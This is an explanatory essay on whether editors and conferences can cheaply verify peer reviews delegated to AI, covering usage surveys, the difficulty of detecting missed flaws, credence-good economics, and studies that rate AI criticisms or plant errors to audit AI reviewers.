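# Can humans cheaply verify expert reviews delegated to AI?

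## What delegating a review to AI means, and what there is to check

In peer review, independent experts, called referees or reviewers, read a manuscript submitted to a journal or conference and write down its faults and merits. An editor or committee then decides whether to publish it. Since about 2023, according to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that read and write text) have been able to take in a whole manuscript and produce a credible review. Many referees now use these models, and a few conferences commission reviews from them. Someone still has to judge whether the reviews are good, and delegation saves no time if that takes as long as reviewing the paper.

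### Who writes reviews and who uses them

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who each return a report, usually a list of criticisms with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. The editor weighs the reports and decides, and the authors use them to revise the paper. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) asked a model to referee finance papers and score their originality, significance, correctness (whether the analysis, design and interpretation convince) and exposition. Human referees weigh the same things. So a review is partly claims about what is in the manuscript, which someone can look up, and partly an opinion about what the work is worth.

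Computer scientists publish much of their research through conferences, and the big ones have a hierarchy of reviewers and chairs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchy at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them. Its 17,886 reviewers read the papers and recommended decisions. Authors could reply to their reviewers before the decision. The 1,728 area chairs managed the reviewers, led the discussion of each paper and wrote a "meta-review" that synthesized the reviews. Senior area chairs discussed the borderline cases, and four program chairs were responsible for the whole process.

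These people need different things from a review. An author wants to know what to fix. An area chair wants to know whether the criticisms of a particular paper are true and serious enough to justify rejecting it. Program chairs cannot read 24,661 papers, so they need to know whether the reviews are trustworthy on the whole.

Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that reviewing is mostly unpaid and that much of it falls on graduate students, postdocs and junior professors. Reviewers are also in short supply. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, and the conference now requires qualified authors to review other people's papers. Roy Perlis, who edits the journal *JAMA+AI*, told the magazine Undark for its article *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* that he has found it harder to recruit reviewers since the pandemic.

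### Three kinds of delegation

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that reads a paper and writes an assessment of it. A review is delegated when the person or body responsible for an expert assessment has an AI reviewer produce it. This definition excludes much everyday AI use, such as having a model help a reviewer understand a paper or polish their own prose. ICML's more permissive 2026 policy allowed both of these uses, but barred reviewers from having a model assess the paper's quality, pick out strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. The definition also excludes feedback that only authors see, such as the comments from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, keeps out of its review process.

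Quiet delegation happens when a referee has an AI reviewer assess the paper and submits the result as their own. The editor may not know there is anything unusual to check. Venues that tolerate some AI use make the referee answerable for the review. Lu and colleagues report that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft with AI if they fact-check the output. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) holds reviewers responsible for whatever a model wrote for them and threatens penalties for false claims and invented references. Both venues assume that the referee can verify the text with a reasonable amount of effort.

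A venue can also commission an AI review openly and set it beside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of this by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) for its 2026 conference. The AI review carried no rating, and AAAI told its reviewers that humans alone would make the decisions. According to Lu and colleagues, the economics journal *Econometrica* runs conditionally accepted papers through an AI tool that checks for technical and expository problems. NeurIPS is trying an approach halfway between commissioned and quiet use, in which it randomly assigns reviewers for each paper either to work unaided or to have a conference-supplied model at hand. Of 1,457 ICML reviewers and chairs who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues, 53.9% favoured some pilot of labelled AI reviews and 29.9% opposed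 one.

The furthest step is to let the AI review decide a submission's outcome. None of the venue rules that Lu and colleagues describe, as they stood on 30 September 2026, gives a model that power. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, write that earlier scholars went no further than recommending AI as a supplement to human review. But a venue could give a model that power without announcing it. If an editor uses an AI score to choose which submissions go on to human referees, the AI review decides the outcome for the rest.

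### How common it is

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers in May and June 2025. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Use ranged from 77% in China to 31% in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). But only about 19% had AI evaluate methods, statistics or experimental design, as News Ghana reported from the Frontiers white paper; most wanted help with drafting, clarity or summaries. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025), based on a smaller survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing, put use lower, at a third of 348 researchers. IOP forbids referees to write reports with generative AI, which may have made some respondents reluctant to admit using it.

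The newest figures come from Kim and colleagues' July 2026 survey of ICML reviewers, in which 50.5% of the 1,311 respondents said they had used a language model while reviewing. The share was 91.5% among those whose policy allowed limited help and 22.5% among those under a complete ban. Among reviewers allowed limited help, 16.2% said they had a model draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% said they had it identify strengths or weaknesses. These uses are closer to delegation, and the policy forbade both. Respondents volunteered, and the conference's top-rated reviewers were over-represented, so the true shares could well be different.

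Surveys depend on honest answers, but ICLR publishes its reviews, so they can be examined directly. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that the software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

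The reliability of the 21% figure depends on the detector. As a control, Emi ran the software on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it mistook no fully human review for a fully AI-generated one. This suggests that such false accusations are rare, though the company was testing its own product. The control is little evidence of how the software handles reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often misclassified polished human reviews as machine-written. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain human judgments that a model reworded. Emi thinks that many reviewers delegated the judgment too, because scores rose with the degree of AI involvement, and rewording alone should not change a score. That is some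 evidence of delegation, but reviewers who use AI may just be more generous, or more hurried, than the rest.

### Two ways a review can fail

Suppose an editor receives an AI review of a paper which claims that a tutoring programme raised pupils' test scores. The review makes four criticisms:

- The sample is too small to support the separate results for boys and girls.
- The authors overlook an earlier trial of a similar programme.
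- The authors tested many outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests.
- The main graph starts its axis at 60 points and so exaggerates the gain.

Three of these are right. The one about the number of tests is wrong, because the correction is reported in an appendix. The review also misses a much worse problem with the paper. The tutored group's average leaves out pupils who quit the tutoring, while the comparison group's average includes every pupil. If the weakest pupils quit, that would have raised the tutored group's average even if the tutoring taught nobody anything.

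The criticism about the number of tests is a false alarm, because the paper does not have that fault. The problem with the quitters is a missed flaw, a real fault that the review does not mention. False alarms lower what statisticians call precision (the share of the review's criticisms that are correct), and missed flaws lower recall (the share of the paper's real faults that the review finds). Both are three out of four here, if the paper has no further faults. But these scores are of little use on their own because they count every flaw equally, and the review missed the one flaw that should decide the verdict on the paper.

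An editor can catch a false alarm much more easily than a missed flaw. If the AI wrongly criticizes the paper for lacking a correction, the editor can open the appendix and find it. With a missed flaw, the editor doesn't know where to look and would have to read the paper as a referee does, considering at each step what could have gone wrong, and might still not find it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that the experimenters had planted in a paper. One experiment cannot establish a general rate, but it is reason enough not to treat a second human review as a reliable standard for checking the AI's.

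A criticism can also be true but trivial, a fault that fits neither definition. Verma reports that committee members and authors in the AAAI pilot felt the AI reviews tended to overemphasize minor issues, and Emi complains of shallow requests for more experiments and examples. Such a review can mislead an editor who trusts its emphasis, even if everything in it is true.

### What would count as a cheap check

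Verification cost, $V$, is the expert time and money needed to find out whether a review is good. Let $R$ be the cost of a fresh review by a competent expert. Checking is cheap when $V/R$ is small, say a tenth or less. Machine time adds very little to the cost of a delegated review. Lu and colleagues mention an experiment in which an AI agent produced referee reports on three finance papers in under two minutes each. Delegation therefore saves about $R - V$ per paper, so if checking costs nine-tenths as much as a fresh review, the saving is a tenth of $R$.

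The hours behind $R$ vary by field and referee, which is one reason to define cheapness as a ratio. Conference workloads give a rough upper limit. Lu and colleagues cite 18,054 reviewers and 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, a little over four reviews each, with two weeks to write them. A reviewer with an average load who did nothing else for two forty-hour weeks could have spent about nineteen hours on each paper, and nearly all reviewers had other work. For illustration, I assume five hours per review.

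The editor of the tutoring paper might then spend five minutes on each of the four criticisms. That is twenty minutes, or 7% of the time a fresh review takes, well inside the limit. She has caught the false alarm and confirmed the other three points, but she has learned nothing about the pupils who quit. Twenty minutes was enough to test whether the criticisms are true, but not whether the review is good. A claim that AI reviews are quick to verify has to cover missed flaws as well as false alarms.

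One way around this is to estimate how often the reviewer fails, rather than check every review. Suppose a conference has commissioned 10,000 reviews from the same AI reviewer. It picks 200 at random and has experts go through each paper in full, which takes five hours per paper. This spot check takes 1,000 hours, or six minutes for each of the 10,000 reviews, which is 2% of $R$. If the experts find that 30 of the 200 reviews missed something serious, the program chairs can estimate a failure rate of 15%, give or take about five percentage points. That may be all they need. It helps the editor with the tutoring paper much less, because she knows the failure rate but still cannot tell whether her review is one of the failures.

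A general reliability figure also has to describe a fixed model and set of instructions. A venue that commissions AI reviews chooses both, so it can test exactly what it uses. When referees delegate quietly, each picks a model and a prompt and may tell nobody, so anyone who relies on those reviews has to judge each one individually.

Four positions have formed around these problems:

- Checking a review properly costs about as much as writing one, so people who delegate must either redo the work or trust the AI; the economist Alex Imas made this argument about ICLR, as Emi reports.
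- People can check AI reviews cheaply, by testing single criticisms against the paper and by measuring the AI reviewer's reliability on samples and planted errors.
- Once an AI reviewer is reliably better than human ones, human review becomes redundant, in the sense that it would never improve a decision already informed by the AI review; the boldest evidence offered for this is King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.
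- Science should keep human judgment even if AI judges better, because reviewing is something that scientists owe one another, a view that Kim and colleagues found among 22% of the ICML area chairs who explained why they had not used a language model.

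## The case that checking a review costs nearly as much as writing one

Imas's argument about ICLR starts from the fact that an editor sends a paper out for review because she lacks the specialist knowledge or the time to judge it unaided. She can rely on the review only if its criticisms are true and it has missed nothing serious. To know that it has missed nothing serious, someone competent has to go through the design, data, analysis and conclusions and ask at each point what could be wrong, which is what a referee does. A complete check of a review therefore takes about as much work as writing a new one ($V \approx R$), so delegation saves almost no work.

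The laborious part of checking a review is ruling out missed flaws, because nothing in the review shows the editor where to look for them. Many delegated tasks are easier to check. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can confirm the solution in a minute because the finished grid contains everything the checker needs.

An editor with the knowledge and time to check the review completely could have reviewed the paper herself. If she lacks either, she has to trust the review. She could hire a second expert to check it, but that expert would have to do a full review too, and the editor would be no better able to judge the second expert's work.

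The argument also applies to human reviewers, since editors have always relied on reviews that they could not fully check. With an AI reviewer, an editor has different evidence for deciding how far to trust the reviewer.

### Services that the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending an older classification that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter summarize in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and can judge a wine by drinking it. After a car repair, the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer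 may have paid for work that nobody did or that he didn't need.

Both worries have counterparts in peer review. Authors who must answer a long list of trivial or mistaken criticisms are doing unnecessary repairs. A referee who submits an AI review as his own takes credit for work he didn't do. Reviews are not pure credence goods, since a failed replication or a retraction sometimes exposes a flaw the referees missed. But that usually happens years later, too late to help the editor decide.

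The comparison is limited because economists who study credence goods mostly worry about fraud, where an expert knows what the customer needs and profits by lying about it. An AI reviewer earns nothing by inventing a criticism, and the main worry is unintended mistakes. Penalties for dishonesty can discourage a referee from submitting a review he hasn't checked, but they don't make the AI's assessment more accurate.

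### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He thought novices could sometimes do better than blind trust, in response to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence novices might use without becoming experts themselves. An editor with a single AI review has no rival expert to compare it with, but she can still ask which of the five would give her grounds to trust it.

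A novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but Goldman points out that some of their statements are "esoteric", meaning that only an expert can assess them. The editor can see whether an appendix reports a correction for the number of tests, but she may not be able to tell whether it is the right correction. In that case, Goldman suggests, she can watch how the experts answer each other, because an expert who rebuts every objection and whose own objections go unanswered probably knows more. Conferences that let authors reply to their reviewers allow this kind of exchange. It can expose false alarms, but authors have no reason to volunteer a flaw that the reviewer missed. Goldman also counts quick, smooth answers as a weak sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can fake it. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so an editor should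 give this sign no weight.

She could also ask whether other experts agree, for instance by running a second AI reviewer. Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement is worth something. Let $H$ be the claim that the paper has no serious flaw, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that the first and second reviewers pass it. When both pass it, the editor should multiply her odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

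The left-hand fraction is what the editor learns from the first reviewer alone. The right-hand fraction is what the second reviewer adds, and it exceeds 1 only if the second reviewer is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of sound papers and 30% of seriously flawed ones, and the editor starts with even odds that the paper is sound. A pass from the first reviewer raises the probability that it is sound to 75%. A pass from the second raises it to 90% if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 75%, and adding more such reviewers wouldn't change it. A second AI review costs almost nothing, but it may add little evidence, since models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes.

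Appraisals by third parties, including credentials, are another of Goldman's sources. A doctorate shows the editor that other experts examined the reviewer and were satisfied. An AI reviewer has no degree, but experts can test it and publish the results. Those results apply only to the model and instructions tested, and an editor outside the field may struggle to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

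Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI reviewer has no rival paper to protect and no friends among the authors, which is an advantage over some human referees. But a reviewer with no stake in a paper can still be incompetent, or biased for other reasons. Goldman thought a bias was hardest to detect when a whole field shared it, because a novice who consults more members of the field encounters the same bias again. A bias in a popular model would be similarly hard to detect, since it would affect reviews at every venue where referees use the model.

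Goldman suggests that past track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't answer a question can't grade an expert's answer to it either, but Goldman notes that some answers become easy to check later. Only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a review can be checked against errors that came to light after the paper was published, or that an experimenter planted. This works better for an AI reviewer than for any human referee, because one model can review thousands of papers with known errors. A good record would give the editor a reason to trust the reviewer, but she couldn't tell from it whether the review on her desk had missed something.

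### What 469 hours of checking bought

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much work it takes to check criticisms. The team, which is not the one that surveyed ICML, recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, to rate reviews of 82 papers in their own fields. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and all came from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the original referees' reports, and the papers' authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts, so the AI reviewers could work from the version the referees saw.

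The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the paper's supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, except for the publisher's sites, which were blocked. The researchers told each model to make at most five criticisms, all significant, and to support each with quotations. They also split the referees' reports into individual criticisms, which brought the total to 2,960.

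The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps:

- Correctness: is the main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions told raters to answer no if they had even a slight doubt.
- Significance: does a correct criticism address something that matters? Raters chose between significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) and not significant.
- Evidence: does the review support the point well enough? Raters answered this only for correct criticisms of at least marginal significance.

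Each scientist also picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The table gives averages across papers. Significance runs from 0 to 2, and the last column is the share of criticisms that got the top rating on all three criteria.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Sufficient evidence | Top rating on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
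| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 significantly outperformed the top-rated human reviewer (p = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important.

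The comparison was not quite even. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, while the AI was limited to five, and nobody had told the human referees to leave out small points. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it could easily have helped, since a reviewer who leaves out minor points ends up with a higher average. The scientists could also tell which criticisms came from an AI, because those had a fixed format. All three models already have successors.

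A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them, on evidence for 88.0% and on significance for only 59.9%. Chance alone could produce high agreement on correctness, because most of the criticisms are correct. Two raters who each marked 90% of them correct at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.28 for correctness. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when most answers are the same, and it was 0.82.

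An editor needs to know whether experts agree about which criticisms are wrong. On the AI criticisms alone, raters agreed about correctness 87.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. If both raters rejected similar shares, these figures imply that each rejected about 13% of the criticisms, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about half the time. An editor who asks one expert to find the incorrect criticisms will therefore get a list that another expert would partly dispute.

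Rating the 2,960 criticisms took 469 hours, or about 9.5 minutes each, so an average AI review of 4.2 criticisms would take about 40 minutes to check. Counting the 908 second ratings separately lowers this to 7.3 minutes per rating and 31 minutes per review. If a fresh review takes five hours, checking the criticisms takes between 10% and 13% of $R$.

These figures may leave out the time spent reading the paper, which is a large part of the work. Kim and colleagues do not say whether the 469 hours include it. The hours average 4.3 for each paper that a scientist assessed, but the researchers also give an average of about three hours per paper. The difference might be reading time, or the three hours might be a rough figure.

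An editor who hasn't read the paper needs more time, whether or not the scientists' total includes reading. If it does, their reading time is divided among about 35 criticisms per paper, while she has only four to check. If it doesn't, she has to add it. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and most came with supplementary material. If reading one closely enough takes an hour, checking a single AI review takes roughly 80 to 100 minutes, or about 30% of $R$.

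An editor can check some criticisms without such reading, such as a complaint about where a graph's axis starts, but others require a lot of it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a paper on air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the authors had described their correction, with an equation, later in the manuscript. The scientists left 37 comments about errors of this kind. An editor may have to search the whole paper and its supplements to confirm that something is missing.

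Judging other criticisms requires knowledge of the field. One of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and nobody expects the authors to publish it. An editor from another field could have confirmed that the details were missing and still given the criticism far too much weight.

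All this effort went into judging criticisms that some reviewer had already made, and nobody searched the papers for flaws that every reviewer had missed. An AI review with five correct, significant and well-supported criticisms would have scored 100%, even if the paper's central result rested on an error that the review did not mention. Kim and colleagues report a figure that they call recall, from an automated test built on the ratings, but it is the share of good human criticisms that an AI reviewer also makes (27% for GPT-5.4, for example), so it does not count flaws that the human referees missed. There may be many of those, since referees of the same paper mostly raised different points. An editor who checks a review for 40 minutes, or 100, therefore gets a fair idea of which criticisms are false alarms but learns nothing about missed flaws.

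### Judging a review as a whole

An editor without 40 minutes might read only the review and judge whether it seems thorough. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested how well people make this kind of judgment. They took one review of each of ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022 and made a longer version that said nothing new. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers to receive either the original or the longer version, along with the paper. None of these participants had handled the paper before.

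The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, against 3.73 for the originals. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review is higher than a randomly chosen rating of its original 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Padding had the biggest effect on coverage, where evaluators rated whether the review "covers all the required aspects", and raised that score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Coverage was the closest the form came to a question about missed flaws, but the padding could not have covered anything that the original left out.

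This is good evidence that a review's length influences even experts' view of it. It is weaker evidence that haste is the cause, because the trial did not vary how long people spent. The evaluators also knew that nothing depended on their answers, and they might have taken more care otherwise. Still, the result suggests that people can't reliably judge AI reviews by how thorough they seem, because a language model can easily produce text of any length. It also casts some doubt on the AI reviewers' high marks for evidence in the study of *Nature*-family papers. The researchers had told the models to follow every quotation with a comment of five to seven sentences, and some of the good marks may have been for length.

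The trial was part of a larger study in which 7,740 people evaluated reviews. When two of them scored the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores, which attributed only about a third of the variation in outside evaluators' scores to the quality of the review and the rest to the evaluator's generosity and noise. Authors were poor judges of the reviews their own papers received, scoring those that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended acceptance.

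Overall judgments of reviews do carry some information about missed flaws. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it and asked editors to rate them. The editors' ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws that the reviewers had reported, but far too weakly to show whether a particular review had missed something serious.

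### How far the argument reaches

The argument is sound when it is about checking one review completely. A complete check includes looking for flaws the review missed, which is most of the work of reviewing, and neither rating individual criticisms nor judging the review as a whole can replace that search. The argument is weaker as a case that incomplete checks are pointless.

The dilemma assumes that a person either can check a review or can't. That is roughly right for an editor who lacks the expertise, but many people delegate because they are short of time. An area chair might be able to review any one of the papers assigned to her, but not all of them. She can check only the one criticism that would justify rejecting a paper, or only the statistics if that is where papers in her field usually go wrong. This takes a fraction of $R$ and will catch some of the flaws the review missed.

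The argument also assumes that the editor must know a review has missed nothing serious, but she has never known that about her human referees' reports. In the planted-error experiment at a machine learning conference, 78 of the 79 human reviews missed the error. An editor who accepts such reviews is relying on a belief about how reliable referees are in general, and it would be odd to demand more of an AI. It would be fairer to require that the AI reviewer miss no more than the referees do. This is a question about rates, so the editor can answer it by spot-checking, at a small fraction of $R$ per review.

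An editor can't rely on such a rate when a referee delegates a review to AI without telling her, because she doesn't know which model wrote it. She can check the criticisms in the review, but to know whether it missed any flaws, she still has to review the paper again or trust the referee.

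## The case that AI reviews can be checked cheaply

People who think AI reviews take little work to check start from the fact that a venue that commissions its own AI reviews knows which model and instructions produced them. It can therefore test that combination as often as it likes. A hospital laboratory checks its blood analyser by running samples with known values through it, rather than by repeating every patient's test. A conference could likewise run its AI reviewer on papers with known faults, measure how often it fails, and rely on that rate for other papers. It could also have software check arithmetic and references, and keep its experts' time for the harder questions.

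### Planting known errors

Nobody can count the flaws a review missed without knowing what flaws the paper has. An experimenter who puts the flaws there herself does know. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review), half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The authors had posted all 30 after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the correct version. The errors were of four types:

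- Citation errors misreport a cited paper. In one preprint, an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays became a lower limit.
- Numerical errors make the paper's figures disagree. One abstract claimed results for 140 dwarf galaxies, though the paper analysed 14.
- Mathematical errors change a formula, for example by flipping a sign or turning a sum into a product.
- General errors range from typos to methods that contradict the results. One planted remark appealed to "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper.

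Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A language model proposed the edits, and a program rejected any that touched more than one passage or stopped the paper from compiling. The team made three flawed copies of each paper, each with up to four errors, and kept a clean copy to count false alarms.

The team tested twelve AI reviewers. Some were a single model given either one sentence of instructions or nearly 6,000 words. Others could run code. The team had built one of the twelve itself, Skepthical, which has separate modules for citations, mathematics and numbers. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that three of the reviewers found.

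| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Astrophysics* | | | | | |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| *Machine learning* | | | | | |
| Skepthical | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
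| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 0.0 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 28.9 | 11.1 |

The best totals were Skepthical's 70.6% in astrophysics and GPT-5.5's 81.1% in machine learning, each give or take about six points. The differences between reviewers are more useful to a venue than these top scores. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini found 11.9%. The long instructions more than tripled Gemini's total. Two small reviewers trained specially for reviewing found under 3% of the errors in either field. A program chair who only read the reviews could easily overlook differences of this size, because people judge thoroughness badly.

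Blatant errors were usually easier to find than subtle ones, except among general errors. In machine learning, the nine capable systems together found 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones were cosmetic slips such as typos, while the clear ones included evidence that doesn't exist and methods that don't match the results. An editor cares much more about the clear ones, so a total that gives both equal weight makes the reviewer look better than it is.

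The clean copies showed how often the reviewers raised false alarms. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms were clearly false, except for the two small reviewers. In machine learning, the share was below 10% for six of the nine capable systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Mathematical criticisms were false much more often than general ones, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general ones. A venue with these figures could send mathematical criticisms to a specialist and accept most of the general ones unchecked. It could also see how many more false criticisms come with a higher detection rate. A shorter prompt of 471 words raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics from 61.3% to 68.9% and its share of false criticisms from 3.4% to 17.1%.

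Models also did most of the marking. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had mentioned each planted error, which took more than 4,000 verdicts. One of the researchers made 132 of these decisions by hand for one paper, without seeing the votes, and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five, the models had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high. The false-alarm figures are less reliable, because the judging models agreed with one another much less when there was no planted error to look for, and no human checked their verdicts. For mathematics, the judge was Skepthical's own module, which may have favoured Skepthical.

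The test cost about $930 in model fees. For a conference with 20,000 papers, that is less than five cents a paper. Setting up the test would also take human labour, but a venue can reuse the software that Zubeldia and colleagues have released.

The method only works for errors that someone can state exactly and locate in the text, because otherwise nobody could grade the reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance, missing controls and inadequate experiments for this reason. The tutoring study's fatal flaw, its handling of the pupils who quit, is more like a missing control than a flipped sign.

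Biswas and colleagues tried to plant more substantial flaws when they tested the AI reviewer from the AAAI pilot. They made 783 changes to 120 published papers, and some of these changes damaged a paper's central argument or its case for why the work matters. The system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors of significance (44.8%). Some of the significance errors appeared in the system's working notes but not in the final review.

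In both studies a language model generated the errors, and an AI reviewer may catch those more easily than the mistakes scientists actually make. A score can also become outdated once authors start tailoring their papers to the AI reviewer.

### Checks that software can run

Some questions about a paper, such as whether the percentages in a table add up to 100, need no judgment. Skepthical's module for numbers uses two models to list the paper's numerical statements, keeps those that appear in both lists, and does the arithmetic with an ordinary program. Its mathematics module uses computer algebra software, which manipulates formulas exactly, and checks that the units match. The citation module downloads the cited paper and uses a model to compare it with the sentence that cites it. An editor can confirm most such findings in a minute or two by repeating the sum or reading the cited passage.

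Requiring an AI reviewer to run a check can matter more than giving it the means to do so. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. One of the others, Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code, can run programs and had the same instructions and access to online papers, but it never downloaded one. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models had memorized enough of the literature to spot many wrong citations without looking them up.

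Software can only check statements that have been selected for checking. Zubeldia and colleagues traced which parts of Skepthical had caught the astrophysics errors. The numbers module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the reviews reported, the citation module 11 of 21 and the mathematics module 7 of 31. Language models that read the whole paper caught the others. The citation and numbers modules missed errors mostly because the system had never picked out the faulty statement. So even these mechanical checks depend on a model noticing what to check, and an editor who sees that the selected calculations were confirmed still doesn't know whether the rest are correct.

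Other software tests experiments by running them. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists a paper's claims and collects evidence on each from the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the authors' code. It labels each claim "supported", "flawed", "questioned" (the authors might be able to answer the doubt) or "unverified". A result from running the code counts only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. One paper presented a program that generates 3D city scenes and claimed that users could control it with text. The system gave the program the prompts "university campus" and then "industrial district", and found that the program passed the same description to its renderer both times. A model that made a single pass over the paper had labelled the claim supported.

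Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers in which human annotators had labelled the claims. For an editor, the most dangerous mistake is a "supported" label on a claim that has a problem. FactReview made this mistake on 207 of 3,050 such claims, or 6.8%. The rate was 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 29.6% for a single call to a model. FactReview flagged 76.4% of the problem claims and left about 17% unresolved. It labelled only 77.6% of sound claims "supported". FactReview did better partly because a program assigned its labels by fixed rules. When a language model applied the same rules to the same evidence, the rate of wrong "supported" labels rose to 12.4%.

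The system cost $3.20 a paper in model fees. Papers on which it completed an experiment cost an average of $14.40, mostly for computing time. At these prices a venue could run it on every submission, but running code helped with very few papers. Only 28 of the 300 had code. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of those, and for 8 it got a result relevant to one of the paper's claims. For the other 292 papers, the labels are based on reading and searching.

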